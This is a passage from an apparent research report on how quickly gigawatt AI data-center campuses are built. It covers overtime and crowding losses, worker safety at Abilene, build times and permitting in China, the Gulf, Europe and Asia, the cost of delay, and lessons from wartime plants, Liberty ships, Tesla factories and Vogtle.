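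Other research finds smaller losses from overtime. Thomas and Raynar's *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* (1997) studied 121 weeks of work on four industrial projects and found productivity losses of 10 to 15 percent for 50- and 60-hour weeks. At those rates, a 60-hour week produces 28 to 35 percent more work than a 40-hour one. The Construction Industry Institute's *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1990) reviewed earlier studies and found that all but one reported lower efficiency as weekly hours rose.

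Adding workers to the same shift avoids fatigue but crowds the site. Workers wait for space, tools and answers from supervisors, and new arrivals may need two or three weeks to reach full speed. In Hanna's model, a trade that peaks at 10 workers, twice its average, loses 9 percent of its productivity. A trade that peaks at 50 workers loses 20 percent at the same ratio and 32 percent when the peak is three times the average.

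One of Hanna's cases shows how a shorter schedule can add labor hours. A contractor in St. Louis had to finish ventilation work in January 2003 instead of May. Its crew peaked at 15 workers, against an average of 6.7, and the job took 4,600 more hours than estimated, an overrun of 45 percent. In the model, crowding accounts for 1,713 of those hours, and the rest are due to causes such as poor management and other trades getting in the way.

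Studies of other trades also find that shorter schedules reduce productivity. *Schedule Acceleration, Work Flow, and Labor Productivity* (Thomas, 2000) examined accelerated electrical projects and estimated a 25 percent loss in one case. *Quantifying the Impact of Schedule Compression on Labor Productivity* (2007) also found losses, using data from 66 mechanical and 37 sheet metal projects.

Hanna's exact percentages may be unreliable. A contractors' foundation published the work, partly to help its members claim compensation from owners, and higher loss estimates would support larger claims. The threshold for crowding, a peak crew of 1.6 times the average, also looks too low, because the peak in Hanna's own benchmark for a normal project is 1.8 times the average.

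It is also unclear how well these results apply to a gigawatt campus, because the crowding model only covers crews of up to about 50. Hanna warns that a second shift may not work on very large projects because there may not be enough managers for two teams. One contractor planned for 80 workers but ended up with as many as 750 after changes to the project, which was too many to manage in two shifts.

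### Opening building by building

Opening a campus in stages lets computing start sooner, but the full campus isn't finished any earlier. The first of Abilene's eight buildings started running 13 months before the last. By Epoch's dates, opening the earlier buildings as they were finished provided as much computing capacity before November 2026 as the full campus provides in 4.7 months.

Opening a campus in phases has few drawbacks if each building has its own power and cooling. However, some crews work near live electrical equipment while others are still building, and the first halls hold older chips than the last. Almost every large campus already opens this way, so few developers would save time by adopting it.

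### Leaving out backup generators

A campus without diesel generators has less equipment to order and may not need an air permit. Leaving them out saves time only if they were holding up the project. At New Carlisle, the generator permit took nine months but arrived about five months before the first buildings opened, so leaving generators out would probably have saved little or no time.

Patel and colleagues found no diesel generators at Meta's tents in 2025. They expected Meta might have to shut down some computing on the hottest days, when power is tight. A power cut is easier to tolerate in training than in a service that customers are using, because a training run can restart from its last saved point. But the cut still stops the whole job, and Meta says frequent failures can prevent a run from making progress.

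Some of the backup has since moved to the gas plants. The plant beside the southern tents has 30 turbines and engines totaling 307.5 MW to guarantee 200 MW, according to the Measured AI newsletter article *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. The developer avoids diesel generators but needs more turbines, which may be harder to get.

### Spare grid capacity and quick approvals

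The largest savings come from finding power that someone else has already arranged. AEP Ohio, the utility around New Albany, finished a substation in August 2025 for an Intel chip factory that had fallen behind schedule. Meta bought land beside it that September and arranged to use up to 250 MW from April 2026 through the end of 2028, Measured AI reports. The agreed date for full supply was seven months after the land purchase. AEP has said transmission in the area will take 7 to 10 years to catch up with demand, according to Data Center Frontier.

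Meta must pay for four temporary power lines and their later removal. It also owes a minimum charge based on 85 percent of its contracted demand, even if it uses less. The arrangement supplies only a quarter of a gigawatt for less than three years, and it exists because Intel was late. Other developers can look for similar cases, but each substation can serve only one or two of them.

Quick approvals are easier to repeat because any developer can build in the same state. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without a permit. Floodlight reports that developers in Texas have built power plants for AI under a light permit that dry cleaners also commonly use. These turbines and plants expose neighbors to air pollution, and the developer risks a court or a later government disagreeing with the state's decision. A grid-powered campus that needs only local approval can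 save time without that legal risk by choosing a county with a quick zoning process.

### Injuries and deaths on fast sites

Working on several phases at once creates particular dangers. Crews may energize switchgear while other trades are still working nearby, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2026). Falls, which caused about 38 percent of US construction deaths in 2024, are a risk from steelwork through roofing. ENR's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* reports that contractors also have to train a workforce that changes quickly.

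Abilene has the most detailed public record of any gigawatt campus. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) describes three accidents there in 2025 that broke workers' legs, based on files from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. An excavator pinned one worker, and a slipping jack knocked another off a ladder. Glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds fell on the third, and the subcontractor told OSHA that its employees "were in a rush to complete the project."

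The sheriff's records list 14 emergency calls from the site since December 2024, some for illness rather than injury. One electrician described working 60-hour weeks in extreme heat, and another said managers had called cold drinking water a luxury. Oracle disputes this description of conditions. Matt Souders, an Oracle executive, wrote in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026) that workers had access to cooled rest areas and that the company had received no reports of anyone discouraging them from drinking water.

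Oracle says Abilene's recorded incident rate is about two-fifths of the industry benchmark, but it declined to give Chow the supporting data. A 2004 study cited by Chow estimated that official logs missed 33 to 69 percent of work injuries and illnesses. Even if Abilene missed 69 percent and the average employer only 33 percent, Abilene's true rate would still be about 14 percent below average. Incomplete records alone therefore don't refute Oracle's claim, but outsiders can't confirm it.

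Oracle also says there have been no work-related deaths in nearly 20 million hours of work. A worker died at the site in October 2025, and the contractor DPR said the death was unrelated to working conditions. Police were still waiting for the autopsy when Chow asked. BriefGlance's *OSHA Alliance Elevates Construction Safety Week's Mission to Cut Fatalities* gives a 2024 national rate of 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time construction workers. At that rate, there would be 0.9 deaths on average in 20 million hours. A site with average safety would have about a 40 percent chance of having no deaths, so Oracle's figure is weak evidence that Abilene is unusually safe.

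Workers have died on other large projects. OSHA investigated a death at a data center that Turner was building for the developer Rowan, according to ENR's *Worker Identified in Fatal Turner Construction Data Center Accident*. At Hyundai's car factory in Georgia, three construction workers died in less than two and a half years, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. At the national rate, roughly one death would be expected among about 5,000 workers, the middle of the range the newspaper reported. The factory had as many deaths as 12 other large car and battery projects in the region combined since 2010, and workplace experts questioned the pace of construction. This is a stronger warning than the Abilene record, though we can't separate the effect of speed from that of poor supervision using one factory.

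## How build speed and permitting differ between countries

A fair comparison between countries needs the same start and end points for each campus, campuses of similar size, and a way to tell slow construction from a shortage of chips. Published comparisons often use different start and end points. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), contrasts 13 months for Abilene's first phase with the six years that the data-center company Colt needed for a 100 MW site in Mumbai. But the six years start when Colt bought the land. An appendix to the study gives about three and a half years for Colt's Mumbai project, apparently counting from its announcement or the start of construction. With that figure and Epoch's 15.9 months for Abilene, Mumbai took less than three times as long, rather than more than five times.

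The build times below run from land clearing to first operation unless stated otherwise. No campus tracked by Epoch AI outside the United States has reached a gigawatt, so the first working building is the only milestone that all these places share. US campuses that broke ground in 2024 or 2025 and are now running took 8 to 16.5 months to reach first operation.

### China

TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that a US data center takes about three years from groundbreaking to a working AI supercomputer, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend." He was probably thinking of the emergency hospital that Wuhan built in about ten days in 2020.

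Satellite records of three Chinese AI campuses don't support a large difference in build speed between countries. The dates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The chips at the VNET campus may belong to ByteDance.

| Site | Work begins | First building running | Months | IT power about 20 months after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | Oct. 8, 2023 | June 11, 2025 | 20 | 42 MW |
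| Zhangbei, Hebei (Alibaba) | May 1, 2024 | Sept. 17, 2025 | 16.5 | 169 MW (expected) |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (VNET) | March 25, 2024 | July 1, 2025 | 15 | 221 MW |

At the same age, Abilene had 206 MW and New Carlisle had 398 MW. Huang's figure of three years is close to the 33 months that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus took, but it is more than twice as long as Abilene took.

The Horinger date is the most reliable of the three because colored smears in the image show that the cooling fans were turning. For Ulanqab, Epoch AI assumed three months of fit-out after the building was structurally complete. The estimate for the first building would be 17 months with Epoch AI's usual assumption of five months, and 18 to 20 months with the six to eight that several US buildings have needed. Zhangbei may have been partly a refit rather than a build on bare land, because Epoch AI describes groundwork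 "around" four buildings and later refers to "upgrading" with new chillers.

China steers much of this construction through a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which favors inland areas with plenty of wind and solar power. Zhangbei County is part of the program. Alibaba already had a large facility there by 2016, according to the sinocities blog post *Mapping China's inland data centers*. In the program's hubs, the local government controls the supply of building land and sells developers the right to use it for a fixed term. It also registers the project, and it usually wants the investment. A state-owned grid company supplies the power. Developers still need environmental approval and an energy review, which checks the design against targets for efficiency and renewable power.

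Local governments were closely involved at two of the sites. VNET announced its signing ceremony with the city of Ulanqab as crews began clearing land, and clearing at Horinger followed an official ceremony. No dates are available for the earlier approvals, so China could still have a large advantage in the months before land clearing.

### Why the largest Chinese sites are smaller

Ulanqab, the largest of the three, has less than a fifth of the IT power of Colossus 2. A lack of electricity doesn't explain the gap. Huang was right that China has far more electricity than the United States, as it generated nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every AI chip it can plausibly make. They put Chinese AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of the US level in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026.

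*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) traces the shortage to US export controls on chipmaking equipment. Less than half of the chips made by SMIC, China's main chipmaker, reportedly worked, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC for the same generation of technology. Dozens of AI developers share the supply, which makes it harder to fill one very large cluster. Those figures are from mid-2025, but the production estimate for 2026 also suggests a shortage.

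The building records are consistent with a shortage of chips, which would give developers little reason to pay for faster construction, but they don't prove there is one. One building at Horinger was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 but didn't start running until May 2026. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks there are in use, based on a reported figure for the area. At Ulanqab, each building in the second group is taking about two years, twice as long as those in the first.

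Chinese data centers also have less computing power per megawatt. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, Horinger about 480 and Zhangbei about 190. Zhangbei seems to use H20s, which Nvidia made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The chip estimates are uncertain, however. Around June 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of Zhangbei's computing power was four times as high as it is now.

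Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will have 700 MW of IT power in September 2027. That would be 0.84 to 0.98 GW of facility power, still short of a gigawatt after 41 months. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all passed a gigawatt within 30 months.

### The Gulf

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Its record so far is short:

- **May 15, 2025:** The US and UAE presidents attend the unveiling, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).
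- **June 9, 2025:** Crews begin clearing land for the first two buildings, by the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.
- **October 2025:** The first 200 MW is on schedule to open in 2026, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gives a more exact target, the third quarter.
- **November 16, 2025:** Both buildings are partly built.
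- **December 2026:** Both are finished, as Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports. Commissioning is only now beginning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

The first 200 MW was still not running after 18 months, which is already longer than the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took. Epoch AI lists it as operational from December 1, but that date is a forecast based on an image more than a year old. If commissioning takes two to four months, the first building will have taken 20 to 22 months.

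Because the government backs the project's land and power supply, the project avoids a contested zoning vote and the ordinary queue for a grid connection. G42, the AI company leading it, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI sites, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whereas a US developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments.

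Construction, equipment deliveries and testing still take time. The same developer's 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late.

Abu Dhabi's data centers depend on the US government for access to chips. Reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At Abilene, 100,000 chips used a little over 200 MW, so filling a gigawatt data center at that pace would take nearly five years, or about three with Vera Rubin chips, which each draw more power. The United States could raise the allowance, but if it doesn't, finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could stand partly empty.

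The Iran war is the other constraint. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the rest of the 5 GW campus across the country, perhaps partly underground, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Work on the first gigawatt is to continue at the original site with added protection. G42 says work is going as planned.

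Epoch AI expects the site to reach a full gigawatt in January 2028, but it had hoped to see eight more buildings start around December 2025, and the developer is only now mobilizing for the next phase. If those buildings start in December 2026 and take 18 months like the first two, the site will reach a gigawatt around June 2028 at the earliest, 36 months after land clearing.

Spare power will also shrink. The full 5 GW campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. On that basis, the first 200 MW would use only about 1 percent as much as the country does, which an existing grid can often absorb. The state can give a campus priority, but it will have to build power plants to supply all 5 GW.

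### Europe

European developers need much the same approvals as American ones. A local authority usually grants building permission, EU law determines which projects need an environmental assessment, and a large set of backup generators needs an industrial emissions permit. European developers often wait longer for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list reported grid waits of up to 10 years in the Netherlands, up to 7 in Germany and 3 to 5 in Spain, compared with 1 to 3 in the United States as a whole. The "up to" figures are worst cases, and Northern Virginia's wait is as long as Germany's.

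The best-documented large campus is at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, where the developer Start Campus plans 1.2 GW beside a closed coal plant. The government declared it a project of national interest in March 2021, according to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* dates land clearing to January 2022 and completion of the first building to October 2024, so the first 33 MW took 34 months. The building got its first AI chips in early 2026, when 12,600 were installed for Microsoft.

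The second building already had its license and was due to start construction by June 2025, according to ECO News' *Start Campus to start construction of second data centre building in Sines* (2025). But Epoch AI first saw land clearing in April 2026, after the Microsoft deal. The building is planned to have about 200 MW and to open in September 2027, or at the end of that year according to the trade publication Capacity. Construction would take 17 to 21 months, little more than half as long as for the first building, even though the second will have six times the power. The site and the country's rules are the same, so the second building is most likely faster because the developer now has a large customer waiting.

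Public programs have moved more slowly. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, and it received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. A year later, nobody had started building one. Abilene had about 100,000 chips running by December 2025.

In April 2025 the Commission also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act, with easier permits for data centers that use energy and water efficiently. In December 2025 it proposed faster environmental assessments and shorter permit deadlines for power grids. The grid proposal probably matters more for a gigawatt campus, given how long the connection takes. France is preparing sites in advance. It has cleared land permits at twelve sites, and says four more near power stations could connect almost immediately. No completed build yet shows how much time this saves.

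### Britain and Ireland

In England, a developer normally applies to the local council, which has 13 weeks to decide on a major project, or 16 if it needs an environmental assessment, though complex cases often take longer. Since January 2026, developers of large data centers can instead ask to use the national route designed for power stations and railways. Examination, recommendation and decision can take 12 months, often after long preparation. The national route has a longer timetable, but a minister makes the decision, so a local council can't block the project, and one order can combine several permissions.

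Getting a grid connection takes longer than either route. It takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The government's AI Growth Zones offer faster planning and cheaper electricity, and aim to connect sites up to five years sooner. Achieving that would save far more time than any planning reform.

Ireland's grid restrictions stopped projects without any change in planning law. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge applications partly by location and by whether a site could generate its own power or reduce its demand. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centers around Dublin before 2028. A policy from December 2025 lets developers connect if they provide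 enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover 80 percent of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power. The policy gives developers a way around the shortage of grid capacity, but the generation or storage has its own delivery times.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using a growing share of its electricity and it had little land to spare. It ended the pause in 2022 but has rationed capacity since. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four operators, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more. Together, these amounts are well short of the capacity of a single gigawatt campus.

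Much of the demand went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, where data centers are going up on former rubber and oil palm plantations (Fortune, 2025). A Johor state committee screens projects, and in 2023 the national utility introduced a fast-track process meant to connect data centers to the grid in about a year. Reported waits for a grid connection in Malaysia as a whole are under three years.

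Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* follows a campus in Johor, Malaysia, from land clearing in June 2023. Two buildings with 50 MW were running by the end of 2024, after at most 19 months. IT power reached 240 MW in January 2026 and an estimated 473 MW in October, after 40 months. Nusajaya has more than twice the power of the largest of the three Chinese sites, and its newer buildings probably hold Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can't legally buy for use in China. The campus took only slightly longer than Abilene to open a first building but much longer to add the rest, growing by about 28 MW a month between January and October 2026, half of Abilene's rate.

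### The places side by side

The table has gaps where no dated AI build is available. The estimates for Britain and Germany come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who start counting after the main permits are granted.

| Place | Approval route | Months to first building | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hubs | Local government supplies land and registers the project; energy and environmental reviews | 15 to 20; approval times unknown | Chips |
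| Abu Dhabi | State directs land and power | More than 18, not yet running | US chip licenses, war |
| Sines, Portugal | National-interest status, then licenses | 34, for 33 MW | Probably customers |
| Germany | Local permit, federal emissions law | No dated build; estimate of 42 | Grid |
| Britain | Council or national route | No dated build; estimate of 34 | Grid |
| Ireland | Local permit and grid connection terms | No dated build | Grid around Dublin |
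| Singapore | Government rations capacity | No dated build | Land and power |
| Johor, Malaysia | State committee, utility fast lane | At most 19 | Power and water |

### What a delay costs a developer

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center in ten countries, not including China. In the United States, the data center would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the developer would lose.

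| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax breaks | $338 million |

A year's delay costs the developer much less than a year's revenue, which would be over $2 billion at the model's prices. The developer also buys the chips a year later and still receives most of the income eventually, so it mainly loses the time value of money. The model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year, so $10 billion received a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. This simple calculation gives a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's figure. A developer that borrows at higher rates, or has already paid for its chips, would lose more.

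The model handles cash flows in whole years, so the estimated cost of a six-month delay is more than half that of a year's delay, and small differences between results mean little. Scaled proportionally to a gigawatt campus, the cost of a year's delay would be about $5.4 billion. This excludes what an AI company might lose by falling behind competitors.

The model implies that a government can help developers about as much by saving them six months as by offering a typical package of state tax breaks. India's 20-year tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW data center over $500 million, roughly the value of opening a year sooner, but the treasury bears the cost.

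The country rankings are less certain than the cost of delay. The model's estimates of the time from approval to first operation are 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 40 in South Korea. The authors have moderate to low confidence in their estimates outside the United States and based the Indian grid figure mainly on two Colt projects. The UAE also loses its lead in their war scenarios. With a six-month delay, more expensive insurance and higher construction costs, a data center there would be worth 1.7 percent less than a US one, instead of 3.5 percent more.

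### Whether rules or power and demand explain the differences

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the rules matter most for build speed. They point out that Abilene received its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks, and that construction at New Carlisle went ahead in parallel with its air permit. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the US, because it lets them start running before every grid upgrade is finished and cuts their output when lines are full. These faster permits and connections did not require better land or more fuel.

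The authors' figures weaken the case that land-use and environmental permits explain the differences between countries, though. The model's timelines start once a project has its main permits, and they still range from 22 to 42 months across countries. Within the United States, the model gives 18 months for projects with on-site power and 30 for those that wait for the grid, a larger gap than the 10 months between the United States and Britain. The authors also write that without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's. But their US estimate for grid-powered projects is still a year shorter than their German average, which includes projects with on-site power.

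Customer demand and chip supply also affect build speed. Construction at Sines was slow until the project had a large customer, even though the government supported it from the start. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. China has land, power and cooperative local governments, but its developers can't get enough chips to fill a gigawatt campus.

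On this evidence, access to power explains more of the difference in build speed between countries than construction permits do. Where a developer has power, chips and a customer, the first building has usually taken 15 to 20 months, whether in Texas, Indiana, Inner Mongolia or Johor. The most important rules are therefore those that determine who may connect to the grid first, whether a campus can connect earlier by accepting occasional power cuts, and whether it may run its own turbines. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if these reduced their demand on the grid 1 percent of the time.

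Lighter zoning and environmental rules could still save a lot of time before land clearing, but nobody has records of that stage that can be compared across countries.

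## What earlier fast industrial projects show

Comparisons with past projects have the same problem with start dates as comparisons between countries. People who want faster AI campuses often cite wartime plants, or the factory Tesla built in Shanghai in a year. Counted from the first site work, the large plants they cite took 12 to 21 months to reach first operation. The first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took about 16 months, so the earlier projects were not much faster.

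| Project | First work | First operation | Months | Peak construction workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford B Reactor, Washington | March 1943 | Sept. 26, 1944 | 18 | About 45,000 for the whole Hanford site |
| K-25 uranium plant, Tennessee | May 31, 1943 | Feb. 1945 | 20 to 21 | About 25,000 |
| First Liberty ship, Baltimore | April 30, 1941 | Dec. 1941 | 8 | No figure for one ship |
| Tesla factory, Shanghai | Jan. 7, 2019 | Dec. 30, 2019 | 12 | No reliable figure |
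| Vogtle Unit 3 reactor, Georgia | March 2013 (reactor concrete) | March 2023 | 120 | About 9,000 for two reactors |

### The Hanford B Reactor

The B Reactor was the world's first full-scale nuclear reactor. It made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the US program to build an atomic bomb, and produced 250 MW of heat but no electricity.

Accounts disagree about when construction of Hanford's B Reactor began. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* and the National Park Service both give June 7, 1943, while the Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October. The chronology in the Department of Energy's *100 Area* supports October for the reactor itself. Crews started the cooling-water works on August 27, the contractor DuPont released the reactor drawings on October 4, and its engineers staked out the building on October 10.

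| Clock starts | Months to first chain reaction | Months to full power, February 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground broken at Hanford, March 1943 | 18 | 23 |
| ASCE's start date, June 7, 1943 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooling-water works, August 27, 1943 | 13 | 17 to 18 |
| Reactor building staked out, October 10, 1943 | 11.5 | 16 |

The 23 months to full power are the best match for a campus reaching a gigawatt. New Carlisle took 25.5.

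The reactor started on September 26, 1944, and shut down on its own the next day (Gerber 1993, *Manhattan Project Buildings and Facilities at the Hanford Site*). Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that sustained it. DuPont had built 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists thought 1,500 were enough. Over the next three months, operators loaded more of them until the reactor could run steadily. It could not have reached full power without the extra channels.

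DuPont saved time by sizing the waterworks from the planned heat output, before it had reactor drawings. It also built three nearly identical reactors. The second and third started up on December 17, 1944, and February 25, 1945, but work on the three overlapped, so those dates are weak evidence of whether DuPont built faster with practice.

Hanford also used far more labor than an AI campus does. An average of 22,000 people worked there, and DuPont had to hire about 94,000 to keep that many. Construction officially ended on March 31, 1945, according to the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization in charge. Two years at 22,000 people is 44,000 worker-years, more than four times the rough figure for Abilene, though those workers also built chemical plants and a town.

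### K-25 at Oak Ridge

The K-25 plant enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. President Roosevelt approved the plant in December 1942 at an estimated $100 million, but it cost $500 million, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. Builders began with the power plant because generating equipment took long to arrive and the government could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority if enrichment failed. They broke ground for the main building in September 1943, before anyone had a working barrier.

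The Department of Energy elsewhere says the building was finished 18 months later, which would be March 1945. But employment peaked in May, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee*, so a lot of work must have remained after that March date.

The builders ran each section as soon as it was ready. They wanted one six-stage cell working early so that, if it needed changes, they could make them in most of the later cells without tearing out finished work (Manhattan District, 1947). An AI developer has the same reason to test one data hall before fitting out the rest. The plant missed its January 1, 1945, target for its first, barely enriched output but reached higher enrichment levels on time or early.

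Comparing K-27 with K-25, an earlier plant at the same site, gives a rough test of how much experience helped. K-27 began operating about ten months after construction started in March 1945, but it had only 540 stages, compared with K-25's 2,892. Its builders completed about 54 stages a month, compared with at least 120 at K-25, which took less than two years. K-27 cost less per stage, $109,000 compared with $173,000, though K-25's total probably includes facilities that both plants used.

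The next plant, K-29, had just over half the floor space of K-27 and drew on lessons from K-25. It still took 17 months to build, from August 1949 to January 1951, according to dates in the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Cold War Expansion*. Wartime urgency and a crew already on site seem to have mattered more to construction speed than knowing the design.

### Liberty ships and the value of repetition

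American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during World War II. They are the best-measured case of construction getting faster with repetition. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took eight months from keel laying to delivery, and the average later fell to about six weeks. The four Kaiser yards at Richmond, California, which also built other ships, employed about 90,000 people at their peak.

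In November 1942, one of those yards launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel. Workers had assembled large sections beforehand, so that figure leaves out much of the work. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the fall in average build time. Labor hours per ship are a better measure, and they roughly halved.

Economists describe such gains with a learning curve. If the first ship takes *H* hours, ship number *n* takes *H* × *n*^(−*b*), where a larger *b* means faster learning. Each doubling of the number of ships built cuts the hours per ship by the same percentage. *Productivity Changes in Selected Wartime Shipbuilding Programs* (Searle, 1945) found cuts of 12 to 24 percent per doubling.

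Researchers dispute how much of this gain came from learning, because the yards were also adding cranes and other equipment. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (Thompson, 2001) used National Archives records of that investment and found that estimates of learning depend heavily on whether they account for it. Part of the gain also came from lower quality. Some hulls developed serious fractures, and a few ships broke in two.

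An earlier draft, Thompson (1997), attributed nearly all of the gain at Calship, one of the largest yards, to equipment, lower quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard. The published paper makes a more moderate claim, which is safer to rely on.

Going from one building to eight at Abilene doubles the total built three times. The eighth building would need 44 to 68 percent of the labor hours of the first, based on Searle's range, but the reduction would be smaller if much of what Searle measured came from new equipment. Crews also work on several buildings at once, so lessons from the first come too late for the next few. A developer has more to gain by taking the same design and crews from campus to campus. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget* (Thompson, 2007) supports this. It found that the yards lost little or none of what they had learned, whereas earlier research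 had found rapid forgetting.

### Three Tesla factories and a nuclear plant

Tesla secured the site for its Shanghai car factory in October 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars to employees on December 30 that year. The city provided the land, state-owned banks lent much of the money, and officials processed approvals while construction was under way. Tesla also had an existing car and production line to copy, and at first it imported most of the parts.

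Tesla took about 21 months to go from site work to first deliveries at its Texas factory and about 25 months at its factory near Berlin. Both factories made their first deliveries in 2022. In Germany, Tesla built under provisional permits, and a court halted tree clearing for several days. Texas approves factories quickly, so permits can't fully explain why the Texas factory took nine months longer than the one in Shanghai. The Texas and German projects were also more ambitious than the Shanghai one, and the pandemic disrupted both.

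Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two nuclear reactors in Georgia that produce about 1.1 GW each, are a slow project on the scale of an AI campus. Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

Vogtle's builders started before the detailed design was complete, as K-25's had, and ordered large factory-built modules. People credit both methods for fast projects. But many modules arrived late or with faults, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The federal license also fixed much of the design, so some changes needed the regulator's approval. K-25's engineers could change a drawing without such approval, and the Army paid the resulting costs.

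### The decline in construction productivity

American construction as a whole has become less productive since the 1960s. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the US Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) reports that output per worker in construction has fallen by roughly 30 to 40 percent since 1970, depending on the measure, while output per worker in the whole economy has about doubled. Taken literally, this means a building now needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as many worker-hours as it would have at 1970 productivity.

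The usual objection to construction productivity figures is that statisticians can't measure output well. A modern building has more wiring, cooling and insulation than an old one, and a price index that misses those improvements understates real output. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses and floor space built per worker, and found that both measures were flat or falling too. Housing is a poor stand-in for data centers, though. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics used price indexes designed for particular kinds of building and found rising productivity in several, including industrial buildings.

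D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, argue that local land-use rules hold back productivity by keeping projects small, which keeps builders small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods. They calculate that homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers, assuming that half the link between size and productivity is causal. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that spending per mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. They think a likely cause is residents' growing power to demand changes, such as noise walls and different routes.

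The theory about small firms hardly applies to a gigawatt campus, which is a huge project run by a large contractor. Residents can still influence such a project, mostly before the land is cleared. If the project is waiting on power equipment rather than labor, low productivity adds more to its cost than to its schedule.

### How often very large projects run late

Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), in *How Big Things Get Done*, report that only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. On average, nuclear plants cost 120 percent more than planned and solar farms 1 percent more. They attribute the smaller overruns on solar farms to repetition, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical parts.

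Figures for schedules alone are scarcer. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar and colleagues, 2014) found that eight in ten large dams finished late and that the average dam took 44 percent longer than planned. *Imagining Construction's Digital Future* (McKinsey, 2016) reported that large projects typically take 20 percent longer than scheduled.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's list has no category for data centers, but Epoch AI's forecasts allow a rough comparison. At the four campuses with a recorded or projected date for reaching 1 GW, that date slipped past Epoch's forecast by about 10 to 35 percent of the time from land clearing to 1 GW. These delays are near McKinsey's average and below the average for dams. Epoch made those forecasts late in construction, however, so delays against the developers' original plans were probably longer.

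A campus also combines different types of projects. Its buildings involve repetitive construction, as solar farms do, but its power supply can be as hard to schedule as any other power plant.

### Which wartime conditions an AI campus has

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Private US campus today | What a government could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
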